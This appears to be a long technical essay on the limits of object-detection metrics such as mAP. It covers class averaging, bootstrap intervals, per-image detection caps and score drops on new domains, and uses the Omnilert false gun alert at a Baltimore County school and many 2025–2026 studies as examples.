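Rarity also changes what a score of 90% means. Suppose a developer calibrated a detector on a set of images, half of which contained a gun, so that nine in ten detections with a score of 90% were correct. That score would then be nine times as common among images with a gun as among images without one. If only one image in 10,000 contained a gun, the odds would be 9 to 9,999, so about one such detection in 1,100 would be correct. How Omnilert computes its probabilities is not public, but any calibration holds only for the prevalence at which developers measured it.

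The armed response came after staff had cancelled the alert, so low precision was only part of the cause. Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the video on a phone and zoomed in, which the inspector general found could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Still, each false alert is another chance for a mistake of this kind. If staff mishandled only one in 1,000, several thousand false alerts would lead to several such incidents.

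A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School. Officers searched the building while students waited elsewhere, and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. Both statements can be true, because a system that refers doubtful images to people is designed to produce some false positives.

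On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board and individual school and police officials. They allege that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (complaint quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*). They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using the system without adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

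The Omnilert case shows how many alerts people have to check when the object is rare, and what can happen when the checking goes wrong. It can't show that a high mAP failed to carry over to the field, because Omnilert does not appear to have published one for its software. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page about the case, the students' lawyers recommend that districts publicly report errors and outcomes. If those reports included the number of false alerts per camera per day, another district could estimate how many to expect on its own cameras before signing a contract.

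## Averaging over classes: how a mean hides a weak class

A school that wants to detect guns and an ecologist who wants to detect one species each care about a single class, but mAP averages over all classes. With K classes, each class's average precision has a weight of 1/K, regardless of how many objects the class has or how serious its errors are. The argument that a detector with a high mAP is reliable therefore depends on a fourth premise, that the average is a fair guide to performance on the classes that matter to the user.

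*C-GAP* (2026), a paper on improving detection of under-represented classes, uses COCO validation images that contain 10,777 labelled people and 283 buses. The person and bus classes each count for 1/80 of mAP, so finding one more bus raises the score roughly 38 times as much as finding one more person.

Two other averages give more weight to classes with more labelled objects. A count-weighted average multiplies each class's AP by its share of the labelled objects and adds the results. A pooled AP ranks the detections of all classes in one list and computes a single AP from it. Researchers call the equal-weight mean a macro average and the pooled AP a micro average.

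### One weak class among ten good ones

Suppose a car's detector has ten common classes, such as lorries and traffic lights, with 1,000 labelled test objects each and an AP of 0.90. An eleventh class, wheelchair users, has 100 labelled objects and an AP of 0.30. The mAP is (10 × 0.90 + 0.30)/11, or 0.845. The developers could raise it by fixing the weak class, or by raising each of the ten good classes by 0.06:

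| Version | AP of the ten common classes | AP of wheelchair users | mAP | Count-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.845 | 0.894 |
| Weak class improved | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Common classes improved | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.900 | 0.953 |

Two changes to a self-driving car's object detector can give the same mAP even if one of them leaves the car as bad at finding wheelchair users as before. Weighting each class by its number of objects makes this worse, because wheelchair users are rare and the average then favours the change that doesn't help find them.

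A high mAP limits how bad one class can be, but the limit weakens as classes are added. If K classes have a mean AP of m, the lowest AP any one of them can have is 1 − K(1 − m), or zero if that is negative. The British wildlife detector's mAP of 0.984 covers 30 classes with labels, so one species could have an AP as low as 0.52 if the detector were perfect on the rest. With 80 classes, the same mAP would allow an AP of zero for one class.

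That is a worst case, and readers can't check how close any species comes to it because Fergus and colleagues don't publish AP for each species. They instead give the detector's mean confidence for each species, which is 0.968 for curlew chicks on the test images, but a detector can be confident and wrong. They advise anyone for whom detecting chicks is critical to test the detector locally.

### Weak classes in published results

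*Example-based Robust Abnormality Detection with Minimal Annotations using Exemplar Med-DETR* (2026), a medical imaging paper, reports a result close to the invented example. It trained Grounding DINO to find ten structures in the chest, with 80 training images for each structure except the heart, which had only five. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 was between 0.94 and 1.00 for nine classes and 0.23 for the heart. The ten values average 0.92, although the paper prints 0.82. The paper's own detector raised the heart's AP to 0.92 and slightly lowered that of three other classes, so the mean rose by only 0.06.

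A detector can be weak on a common class too. Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, tested six small detectors meant to warn blind or distracted pedestrians about 25 kinds of obstacle. YOLO12n had an mAP@50 of 0.878 and the highest average recall of the six, 0.889. But its recall for dustbins was 0.643, so it missed 16 of the 45 in the test images, and none of the other five got above 0.68. Dustbins are the eighth most common class in the training set, with 1,351 labelled boxes.

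Fire hydrants have only 205 training boxes, yet all six detectors found all 25 hydrants in the test images. This may be due more to the photographs than to hydrants being easy to detect, because every hydrant in the dataset comes from the researchers' own photography campaign.

Zandi and colleagues report average recall as a plain mean over 25 classes, so people and cars together carry only 2/25 of the weight. The paper warns that these two classes dominate the aggregate score, but that would be true only of a score pooled over all objects. Weighting YOLO12n's recall by object count would give 0.881 instead of 0.889, so the two averages nearly agree here, and both hide the low recall on dustbins.

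A class that never occurs in the test images has no AP, so the mean can't reflect failures on it. *Automated sign detection across the Electronic Babylonian Library* (2026), a paper on reading cuneiform tablets, lists the ten rarest signs in its training set with their mAP@50:95-style scores. One of the ten has no score because it never occurs in the test images. Most of the others scored between 0.23 and 0.30, not far below the common signs, but one scored 0.076 and another 0.000.

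### Why AP is noisy for a class with few test objects

A detector that finds eight of a class's ten test objects without false positives has an AP of 0.80, and finding one more or one fewer by chance changes that to 0.90 or 0.70. A single false positive ranked above all the correct detections can lower the AP by nearly as much.

Suppose a detector finds each object of a class with probability 0.8 and never raises a false positive. On a very large test set, its AP would be about 0.80. On test sets with ten objects of the class, it would find between six and ten of them about 97% of the time, giving an AP between 0.60 and 1.00. With 1,000 objects, its AP would usually fall between 0.775 and 0.825.

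Noise in one class's AP barely affects the mean. In a benchmark with 80 classes, a change of 0.1 in one class's AP changes mAP by about 0.001. mAP can therefore stay nearly the same from one test to the next while the AP of the class a user needs changes a lot.

### How to put an interval on it

The usual way to measure the noise is the bootstrap, which simulates new test sets by drawing from the old one. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how that competition did it, following PASCAL VOC. For one class, the steps are:

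1. From the N test images, draw N at random with replacement, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the class's AP on the drawn images. The detector doesn't have to run again, because its detections are already stored.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times and sort the results. Cutting off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% leaves a 95% interval.

If a class has ten objects in ten different images and a detector finds eight with no false positives, its average precision is 0.80. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.0, which is too wide for a reader to rely on the 0.80.

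This works only if the images are independent. *RipBench* resamples its 71 test videos instead of their frames, because models tend to succeed or fail on a whole video. *WildBox* (Shukla, Meier and colleagues, 2026) labels African wildlife in drone footage at ten frames per second, and its validation set has 110 giraffe boxes. One giraffe in view for 11 seconds could produce all 110, so the number of boxes is a poor guide to how many different giraffes the detector was tested on.

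The bootstrap also fails when a detector makes no mistakes on the class. All six pedestrian-warning detectors found all 19 traffic barrels in their test set, so every resample gives a recall of 1.00 and the interval has no width. But a detector that misses 15% of barrels overall would still find all 19 about one time in twenty. Zandi and colleagues warn readers about this class and others with fewer than 30 test objects.

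The choice of bootstrap matters when averaging over classes. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated test sets for 24 medical imaging tasks and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. Macro averages needed more test cases than micro averages to give reliable intervals. For macro-averaged AP, the "basic" bootstrap, which flips the percentiles around the measured score, did better than the percentile method in the steps above, although it was usually the worst choice for other measures. The tasks were classification and segmentation, so the result may not carry over exactly to object detection.

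A tester can also reduce the noise by collecting more images of rare classes. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026), a study of short-wave infrared cameras for driving, favoured images with rare classes in its 800-image test set, but still had too few cyclists in snow for a reliable score. The extra images also make rare objects more common in the test set than on the road, which tends to raise their precision.

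### The cap on detections per image

In principle, each class's AP is independent of the others, but when classes share a limit on detections per image, boxes from one class can displace boxes from another. The effect is small with 80 classes but large on LVIS, which has 1,203 classes and allows 300 detections per image, so a detector can't return even one box per class in an image.

In *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) show that a detector can raise its mean AP by discarding a detection that is certain to be correct. Their example is much like this one. A detector finds two badgers, both certain to be correct, and a fox that is 80% likely to be correct, but only two detections are allowed per image. Keeping both badgers gives an AP of 1 for badgers and 0 for foxes, for a mean of 0.50. Replacing one badger with the fox gives 0.5 for badgers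 and, on average, 0.8 for foxes, for a mean of 0.65.

To test this on LVIS, they took the output of an ordinary Mask R-CNN and kept only the 10,000 most confident detections of each class across the whole validation set. This freed places in crowded images for rarer classes. They also tried simply raising the limit. The scores below are mAP@50:95, and the rare classes are the 337 with only a handful of training examples:

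| Detections allowed per image | LVIS, all classes | LVIS, rare classes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 37.4 |
| 300 (the LVIS limit) | 22.6 | 12.6 | 37.5 |
| 300, after keeping 10,000 per class | 23.8 | 15.5 | not tested |
| 5,000 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 37.5 |

Without any change to the detector, reordering gained 1.2 points, about as much as a typical new method at a leading conference. The limit had excluded many correct detections of rare classes.

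Dave and colleagues proposed two replacements. The first, AP-Fixed, drops the limit on detections per image and counts each class's 10,000 most confident detections over the whole test set, so one class's detections can no longer displace another's. Several published improvements shrank under AP-Fixed. The best of the new training methods they tested gained 2.4 points over the baseline under the old rule, but only 0.8 under the new one. Larger networks kept most of their advantage, which suggests that they really do detect objects better.

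The second, AP-Pool, is the pooled AP described earlier. Unlike AP-Fixed, it also reflects whether scores are comparable across classes. A detector could score all its banana detections above 0.5 and all its person detections below 0.5 without lowering its AP-Fixed. A system with a single threshold of 0.5 would then report bananas but no people. Separate thresholds for each class would solve this, but rare classes have few examples for setting them.

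*FocusOVD* (2026), which reports results on both COCO and LVIS, still keeps at most 100 detections per image. In Dave's test, that limit cut the Mask R-CNN's score on rare classes to a third of its score with a limit of 5,000, though the loss may differ for a newer detector.

Detectors can now do as well on rare classes as on frequent ones, at least on average. *ExDet* (2026), which uses a detector built on a model pretrained on images and text, reports a mean average precision of 40.1 on LVIS's rare classes and 38.2 on its frequent ones. But a mean can still hide single classes that fail completely. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) examined the least frequent LVIS classes one by one, and none of its detectors scored above zero on any of them except subwoofers.

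### The defence of equal weights

The best argument for weighting classes equally is that the obvious alternatives are worse at revealing poor performance on rare classes. *MS-YOLO* (2025), a detector for infrared images, has an mAP@50 of 0.484. It scores 0.814 on cars and 0.714 on people, which together make up 70% of the test objects. A count-weighted average would be at least 0.54 even if the detector scored zero on everything else. The low mAP is a useful warning that the detector does poorly on several classes, including trucks.

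Pooling can also hide poor performance on some classes. When Dave and colleagues recalibrated a detector's scores class by class, AP-Pool rose from 27.8 to 29.5, even though the pooled score for rare classes alone fell from 16.1 to 12.8.

Averaging AP over classes is defensible when users care about all the classes roughly equally, as in a survey that has to record every species, and when each class has enough test objects to give a reliable AP. It is also easier to defend with ten classes than with a thousand, because failure on one class in a thousand hardly changes the mean.

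The mean also depends on the class list, which determines how much weight each animal gets. Shukla and colleagues treat plains zebras and Grévy's zebras as two classes but put black and white rhinos into one, so zebras make up a third of their mean and rhinos a sixth. The British wildlife detector has separate classes for male and female capercaillie, a large grouse, which gives that bird twice the weight of the badger. A calibration pole counts as much as the badger. The designers chose these classes for practical reasons, not to reflect what matters most.

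Equal weighting keeps common classes from dominating the score, but it doesn't account for some classes being more important than others. Reinke and colleagues list unequal importance of classes among their pitfalls for this reason. In the wheelchair example, the critical class makes up 1% of the objects and equal weighting gives it 1/11 of the score, which is probably still far too little for a class that affects pedestrian safety.

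### Reporting each class

Users could choose their own class weights. If the wheelchair-user class counted for half the score, the original detector would get 0.60, the version with better common classes 0.63, and the version with the improved weak class 0.90. But any average lets a gain in one class offset a loss in another, whereas a minimum for each critical class, such as a recall of 0.90 at the operating threshold, does not.

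To apply a minimum to each class, users need its number of test objects, its AP with a confidence interval, and its recall and false positives per image at the threshold they will use. A paper with hundreds of classes can put the full results in a data file and print only the worst classes.

Per-class results can also change what a developer does next. Among the six pedestrian-warning detectors, YOLOv9t has the best mAP@50 and YOLO12n the best average recall, but neither has high enough recall on dustbins. A team that saw only the averages might spend its time choosing between these two models, when more varied photographs of dustbins would probably help pedestrians more.

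## How far scores fall on images from new places

A confidence interval around a detector's average precision (AP) accounts for random variation between sets of test images from the same source, but not for the change in AP when the detector is used on a farm, in a flooded town or in a hospital that supplied none of those images.

In its strong form, the fifth premise in the argument from a high mAP to a reliable detector is that the score carries over to new places. A detector with an mAP of 0.90 on its own test set would then score about 0.90 elsewhere. Researchers test this by training a detector on one collection of images and scoring it on another with no further training. They compare the result with its score on held-out images from the first collection.

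### Weed detectors on unfamiliar fields

In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO26s, a small, fast detector, on each of seven public collections of weed images in turn, and scored it on all seven each time. The collections include maize fields filmed from farm vehicles, cotton fields photographed with smartphones, fallow land filmed with a GoPro, and gardens.

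The collections have labels for different plants, so the team merged all weeds into one class. It dropped the crop labels but left the crops in the pictures, so a box around a maize plant counted as a false positive. This is hard on a detector whose training images contained no maize, but it is realistic, since a sprayer that mistakes maize for weeds will kill the maize.

YOLO26s had an average mAP@50:95 of 0.603 on the collection it was trained on and 0.148 on the others, a drop of about three quarters. The best of the 42 transfers between collections scored 0.562, with a detector trained on MultiWeedSpecies and tested on PalmerAmaranth, which labels only Palmer amaranth. The next best, from CottonWeedDet12 to PalmerAmaranth, scored 0.551. Both training collections include Palmer amaranth. A detector trained on PalmerAmaranth itself scored 0.72.

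Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, included two fields that differ much less. They photographed weeds in cotton from a drone at 25 feet, following the protocol that another team had used over a soybean field in the same region. For contrast they added CottonWeedDet12, which consists of ground-level photographs. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on each collection, again with a single weed class. These are the mAP@50 scores, with home scores in bold:

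| Trained on | Tested on aerial soybean | Tested on aerial cotton | Tested on CottonWeedDet12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial soybean | **76.8** | 7.5 | 18.8 |
| Aerial cotton | 57.8 | **37.4** | 31.8 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | 6.0 | 1.5 | **94.5** |

The detector with the highest home score, 94.5, was nearly useless on both sets of drone images, while the one with the lowest, 37.4, scored higher on soybean images than at home.

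A score can rise on new images because it depends on how hard the images are as well as on how good the detector is. Soybean is the easier field, since a detector trained and tested there scores 76.8, while one trained and tested on cotton scores 37.4. The soybean detector lost 69.3 points when tested on cotton. The harder images account for 39.4 of those points, and training on the wrong field accounts for the other 29.9. A buyer who knows only the home score can't predict either loss.

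Prabhakar and colleagues also measured how much a few labelled local images help. Five soybean images raised the CottonWeedDet12 detector's score from 6.0 to 40.9, and 25 raised it to 65.4. On aerial cotton, 25 images raised its score only from 1.5 to 3.3. The detector may already have learned what a weed looks like but not how small one appears from a drone.

### The same kind of image from another place

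The weed collections differ in camera, height and species as well as in place. Satellite images make it easier to isolate the effect of place, because one collection can cover many places. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, built three such tests. The first divides images with 16 classes of object into tropical, dry and temperate climate zones. In the other two, detectors must find damaged and undamaged buildings, after floods in India and the United States in one and after four hurricanes in North America in the other.

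Six detectors were trained on each place separately. The table shows mAP@50:95 scores for two of them: Faster R-CNN, an older design, and Grounding DINO, which its developers first trained on a large collection of images with text. When a test has more than one other place to train on, the "trained elsewhere" figure is an average.

| Place tested | Faster R-CNN, trained there | Faster R-CNN, trained elsewhere | Grounding DINO, trained there | Grounding DINO, trained elsewhere |
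|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical zone | 7.2 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| Dry zone | 7.5 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Temperate zone | 7.7 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Floods, United States | 25.5 | 1.8 | 31.3 | 10.8 |
| Hurricane Florence | 34.5 | 8.6 | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| Hurricane Michael | 18.6 | 6.5 | 24.2 | 9.3 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 25.1 | 3.7 | 31.0 | 7.7 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

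Every score is lower for detectors trained elsewhere. The relative loss across the six detectors ranges from 7% in the dry zone to 93% for Faster R-CNN on the American floods. A small relative loss doesn't make a detector useful. Grounding DINO lost little in the dry zone, but its score was only 10.8 to begin with. Objects in these images are tiny. Each pixel covers 0.3 metres, so a car is about 15 pixels long.

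Some of the drop in scores between hurricanes may come from a different proportion of damaged buildings rather than from how the buildings look. About 21% of the labelled buildings in the Florence test images are damaged, compared with 81% in the Matthew images. That difference alone would change the precision for each class.

Training on several places helps. When Al-Emadi and colleagues trained Grounding DINO on the three other hurricanes together, its score on Florence rose from 17.4 to 28.2, compared with 39.6 when it was trained on Florence itself. On Harvey, its score rose only from 7.7 to 9.4. Zdraveska and colleagues trained one detector on all seven weed collections, and it did well on most of them. That result is little evidence of how the detector would do in new fields, because every test collection had also supplied training images.

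### Two small falls

A detector can keep most of its score on images from new places. Wang (2025), in *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures*, trained a detector to spot workers without protective equipment. The images came from 42 surveillance cameras at seven South Korean building sites, from cameras on workers' helmets, and from two public collections. On test images from this pool, AP for workers without a helmet was 92.4 at an IoU threshold of 0.50. On four other public collections, which include many pictures from web searches, it was 87.3, 88.2, 85.9 and 87.1. Averaged over COCO's ten thresholds, AP fell by a similar amount, from 68.2 to between 60.4 and 62.6.

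Two of those four collections had supplied training images, so they were not entirely new to the detector. It scored 85.9 and 87.1 on the other two, so the loss is still 5 to 7 points when only those are counted. The comparison covers only missing helmets, the detector's best class on its own test images, because the public collections had too few examples of missing masks, vests, gloves or shoes.

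Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller drop in *FAD-YOLO*, for a detector that finds and distinguishes two early forms of lung cancer on CT scans. They trained it on scans from one Chinese hospital and kept each patient's images in the same data split. mAP@50 was 93.6 on 317 held-out images from the hospital and 91.7 on 300 images from a public collection. Precision and recall each fell by about 3 points, to 90.7 and 90.2.

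The same team chose and labelled the public images, using the procedure it had followed for its own. This removes differences in labelling rules, which helps isolate the effect of the new source but makes the test easier than a real move to another hospital. The team chose only images that showed one of the two cancers, so the test can't measure how many false alarms the detector would raise on healthy lungs. The home test has only 34 lesions from 30 patients, in 317 images, so a difference of 1.9 points could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary and ask for tests at more hospitals.

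With those reservations, both studies are evidence that a detector can score nearly as well on images from new places. A worker's bare head looks much the same in Seoul as in a picture from a web search, and CT scanners image the chest at similar scales. Neither test introduced a new camera height or a new kind of object.

### What separates large falls from small ones

For weed detectors, the size of objects in the image seems to matter most. Prabhakar and colleagues found that typical box size differed between their collections by nearly three orders of magnitude, even after they resized all images to a common input size. Their aerial cotton detector kept most of its usefulness on a different crop photographed from the same height, but the CottonWeedDet12 detector scored 1.5 on the same crop photographed from a different height.

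Detectors trained on CottonWeedDet12 did well on PalmerAmaranth in one weed study and badly on aerial soybean images in the other, although both test collections label pigweeds, the group that includes Palmer amaranth. PalmerAmaranth has 1.4 labelled plants per image and CottonWeedDet12 has 1.7, which suggests that both contain close-up pictures. The four weed collections that transferred best have between 1.4 and 2.7 labelled plants per image. ACRE, whose images come from a robot with a downward-facing camera, has 57 and transferred poorly.

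Image collections always differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't prove that object size causes scores to fall. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) avoided this problem by editing COCO validation photographs to resize one object in each and leave the rest alone. When the object was shrunk, five detectors missed it 106% more often on average. Enlarging it reduced misses by 8.5%.

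Scores also depend on the background. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked objects in the unedited photographs by how strongly each class is associated with the kind of scene it appears in, and divided them into fifths. AP was highest for the middle fifth. For the fifth least associated with their scenes, AP was 23% to 35% lower, and the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects. Detectors apparently use the surroundings to help identify objects. This is a particular weakness of camera-trap models. According to Fergus and colleagues, earlier work found that such models learn to link a species with the vegetation and lighting at the cameras that photographed it.

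A varied training collection loses less than a narrow one. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same Faster R-CNN on four collections: COCO and Objects365, which show everyday scenes, and Cityscapes and BDD100K, which show streets from a car. They scored only the classes that each pair of collections had in common. These are the mAP@50:95 scores:

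| Trained on | Tested on COCO | Tested on Objects365 | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.046 | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Objects365 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 0.268 | 0.103 |
| Cityscapes | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.402 | 0.025 |
| BDD100K | 0.019 | 0.102 | 0.275 | 0.298 |

(The paper's discussion reads these results with the training and test collections exchanged. The table here follows the column headings in the paper, which agree with its abstract.)

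Cityscapes and BDD100K share eight classes and a similar viewpoint, but BDD100K also includes night, rain and snow. The detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, while the one trained on Cityscapes scored only 0.025 on BDD100K. Detectors can therefore transfer well in only one direction between two collections that look alike.

Differences in class names explain little of these losses. Chakraborty and colleagues converted each predicted class to the nearest class name in the test collection and rescored the detections, which recovered between 0.012 and 0.036. Differences in the rules for drawing boxes are harder to rule out. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports that a grape mildew detector's mAP@50 fell from 0.371 to 0.001 on another collection with the same two diseases. One would expect a score this close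 to zero if the two sets of annotators had boxed different things, such as whole leaves and single spots.

Detectors may also work better in new places if they only sort objects into broad classes, because it is easier to tell an animal from its background than a polecat from a mink. Fergus and colleagues attribute the wide applicability of MegaDetector, a popular camera-trap tool, to its reporting only "animal", "person" or "vehicle". They cite F1 values between 0.87 and 0.96 for it across varied projects.

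### Misses or false alarms

A fall in mAP doesn't show whether a detector has begun to miss objects in the new place or to raise more false alarms.

In *ContextShift*, detectors did worse on new backgrounds almost entirely because they missed objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues took photographs with a single labelled object, such as a vehicle or an animal, and replaced the background with a natural scene that contained no detectable objects. They ran five detectors at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25. The table compares results on the original photographs with results on the new backgrounds, averaged over those that suit the object well and those that suit it badly.

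| Detector | AP@50 retained | Change in missed objects | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% |
| YOLO26 | 93% | +159% | −48% |

YOLO26 lost only 7% of its AP but missed more than two and a half times as many objects. This is partly because it missed few objects to begin with, so a modest loss of recall was a large relative increase in misses. For example, a detector that missed 5% of objects would miss 13% after a 159% increase. False positives also fell by half, which raised precision and offset some of the effect of the lost recall on AP.

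Zlotnikov and colleagues found that lowering the operating threshold recovers only some of the missed objects, because most of them had no box in the detector's output. On the least suitable backgrounds, the share of objects with any box around them, however low its score, fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%.

Detectors that lose similar shares of their mAP can also differ widely in how much their misses increase. Zlotnikov and colleagues compared detectors that lose between 49.6% and 50.8% of their mAP on COCO-O, a collection of sketches, cartoons, paintings and other unusual pictures of COCO's classes. On the edited photographs, misses rose by 23.5% for one of these detectors and by 71.8% for another.

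The edited pictures are artificial, but the unedited photographs showed the same pattern more weakly. Al-Emadi and colleagues, however, found a different pattern when they used TIDE, the toolkit that sorts errors by type, on detectors that moved from tropical to dry images. Classification errors lowered scores the most in all three detectors they examined, followed by missed objects for Faster R-CNN and false detections on empty background for Grounding DINO and GLIP.

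### Home scores that were too high to begin with

Some of the apparent drop in a new place occurs because the score on images from the original place was too high. This happens when the training set contains near-copies of the test images, which researchers call leakage.

Randomly splitting camera-trap images can easily put near-copies of test frames in the training set. Suppose a camera takes three frames of each passing animal, and a random split puts 80% of all frames in the training set. For a frame in the test set, the chance that neither of its two companions is in training is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The other 96% of test frames have at least one near-copy that the detector has learned from.

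Suppose 96% of the animals in the home test have near-copies in the training images, and the detector finds 98% of those animals and 85% of the rest. Its recall on the home test would be 0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.85, or about 0.975. If its recall in a different wood is 0.80, the move appears to lower recall by 0.175. But its recall on new animals at the home cameras was only 0.85, so just 0.05 of that drop comes from the move.

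The effect in real data ranges from large to almost nothing. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of programs that recognise retail products, found that after a random split by file name, 60.5% of test images had an exact copy in the training set. Accuracy was 43.8% on those images and 28.7% on the rest. Accuracy on the whole test set would be about 38%, well above the accuracy on images the program hadn't seen.

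*E-Waste-Bench* measured a much smaller effect, also for classifiers. In its dataset, 37% of test images have a near-duplicate that the split keeps out of training. Letting these near-duplicates into training raised accuracy by 3.0 points when a model had made the test labels, but by less than 0.1 points when people had made them. The labelling model probably gives the same wrong label to both copies. A classifier that learns the mistake from one copy is then marked correct for repeating it on the other, unless people made the test labels.

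Standard benchmarks have less overlap. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that about 3% of COCO's 2017 validation images overlap with its training images, even by a loose criterion. Collections from vehicles can have more overlap because cars drive the same streets repeatedly. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the scores of programs that draw road maps fell significantly when researchers separated the training and test areas in two driving collections.

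Leakage may have raised some of the home scores in the studies above. Five of the seven weed collections had no official split, so Zdraveska and colleagues divided them image by image at random, and Wang did the same with frames from continuous video. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their data by patient, which may be one reason their detector lost so little. But leakage can't explain the largest losses, because even the 15-point gap between the product images with and without twins is much smaller than a fall from 94.5 to 1.5.

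### Whether public collections exaggerate the problem

A company that sells detectors could object that these experiments are unfair, because the public collections come from teams that never planned to share a detector and differ in camera, camera height, species and labelling rules. A maker of weeding machines would train on images from its own camera, mounted at the height customers will use. Its test set would resemble a customer's field far more closely than CottonWeedDet12 resembles a drone survey.

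The objection is right about the most extreme results, since nobody who had looked at the images would install a detector trained on close-up photographs in a drone. The 0.148 average for weeds shows what happens when someone picks a public detector without checking where its images came from, and it doesn't predict the score of a product whose developers controlled the camera. The aerial cotton detector is a better guide to what such a product might lose. On soybean images taken under the same drone protocol, it scored 57.8, while a detector trained on soybean scored 76.8.

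Scores still fall when the camera is controlled. The soybean detector scored 7.5 on cotton fields, compared with 37.4 for a detector trained on cotton fields, although both surveys followed the same protocol. Each satellite test used a single collection of images, yet scores fell by 53% to 86% between hurricanes when detectors were trained on one storm at a time. The landmine detectors lost 45 points between Italy and the United States even after one team relabelled all the images.

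The nearest thing to a product's own field in these studies is a test on samples from working pollen traps, which draw air past a sticky strip. Biricz, Magyar and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and scalable training set generation for automated pollen monitoring*, trained detectors on microscope slides of pure ragweed and marsh elder pollen from Hungary. They tested them on other parts of the same slides, on slides from other sources, and on Hungarian air samples full of dust and debris, where they looked only for ragweed. These are the mAP@50:95 scores for two versions of the detector that differ in the network that processes the image:

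| Image-processing network | Same slides | Other reference slides | Real air samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.697 | 0.485 | 0.559 |
| Large vision transformer | 0.666 | 0.527 | 0.192 |

Biricz and colleagues consider the same-slide scores inflated because the test regions look so much like the training regions. The ResNet-50 version scored a fifth lower on the air samples than on the same-slide test, and the transformer version scored 71% lower. The air samples come from the setting the detectors were built for, in the country that supplied the training slides. A developer who saw only the same-slide scores would have expected the two versions to perform almost equally.

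*E-Waste-Bench* also reports a drop for classifiers of data-centre hardware. Accuracy was 64.3% over the whole test set but 42.1% on photographs from marketplaces and auctions, which are the closest match to the equipment a recycler would receive.

These small losses don't prove that a company's detector would also lose little, because Wang's detector had already learned from varied sources and Chen's team selected the outside images by the same rules as its own. A company that trains on many sites and keeps its labelling rules the same could reasonably expect a modest loss, but it would still have to measure it. Classifiers of camera-trap images, a field with long experience, give an idea of the range. Fergus and colleagues cite a model trained on American images that had 81.8% accuracy on Canadian ones, and a model from Gabon that reached 90% on images from 227 camera stations it had not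 seen.

A detector's score can change even if the detector stays at one site, so a score from last summer's images may be out of date. Fergus and colleagues mention recent work arguing that conservationists care less about moving a model to a new site than about keeping it reliable at a fixed one as the ecosystem and the cameras change.

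## Whether the detector with the higher score stays ahead in new conditions

A buyer choosing between two detectors needs only the weak form of the fifth premise, that their ranking holds in new conditions even if their scores don't. The weed studies provide little evidence on this because they mostly compared training collections. Researchers test it by training many detectors on the same images, ranking them on held-out images from the same source, and ranking them again on images from elsewhere.

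### Classifiers on a line

The best evidence that the ranking carries over to new conditions comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on its home test set against its accuracy on a different set of images, and used R² to measure how closely the points followed a straight line. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where a small change in accuracy is a large proportional change in the number of correct answers or errors.

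| Home images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A new test set built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (web photographs) | A new test set built in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | Cameras not used in training | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Cameras not used in training | 63 | 0.536 |

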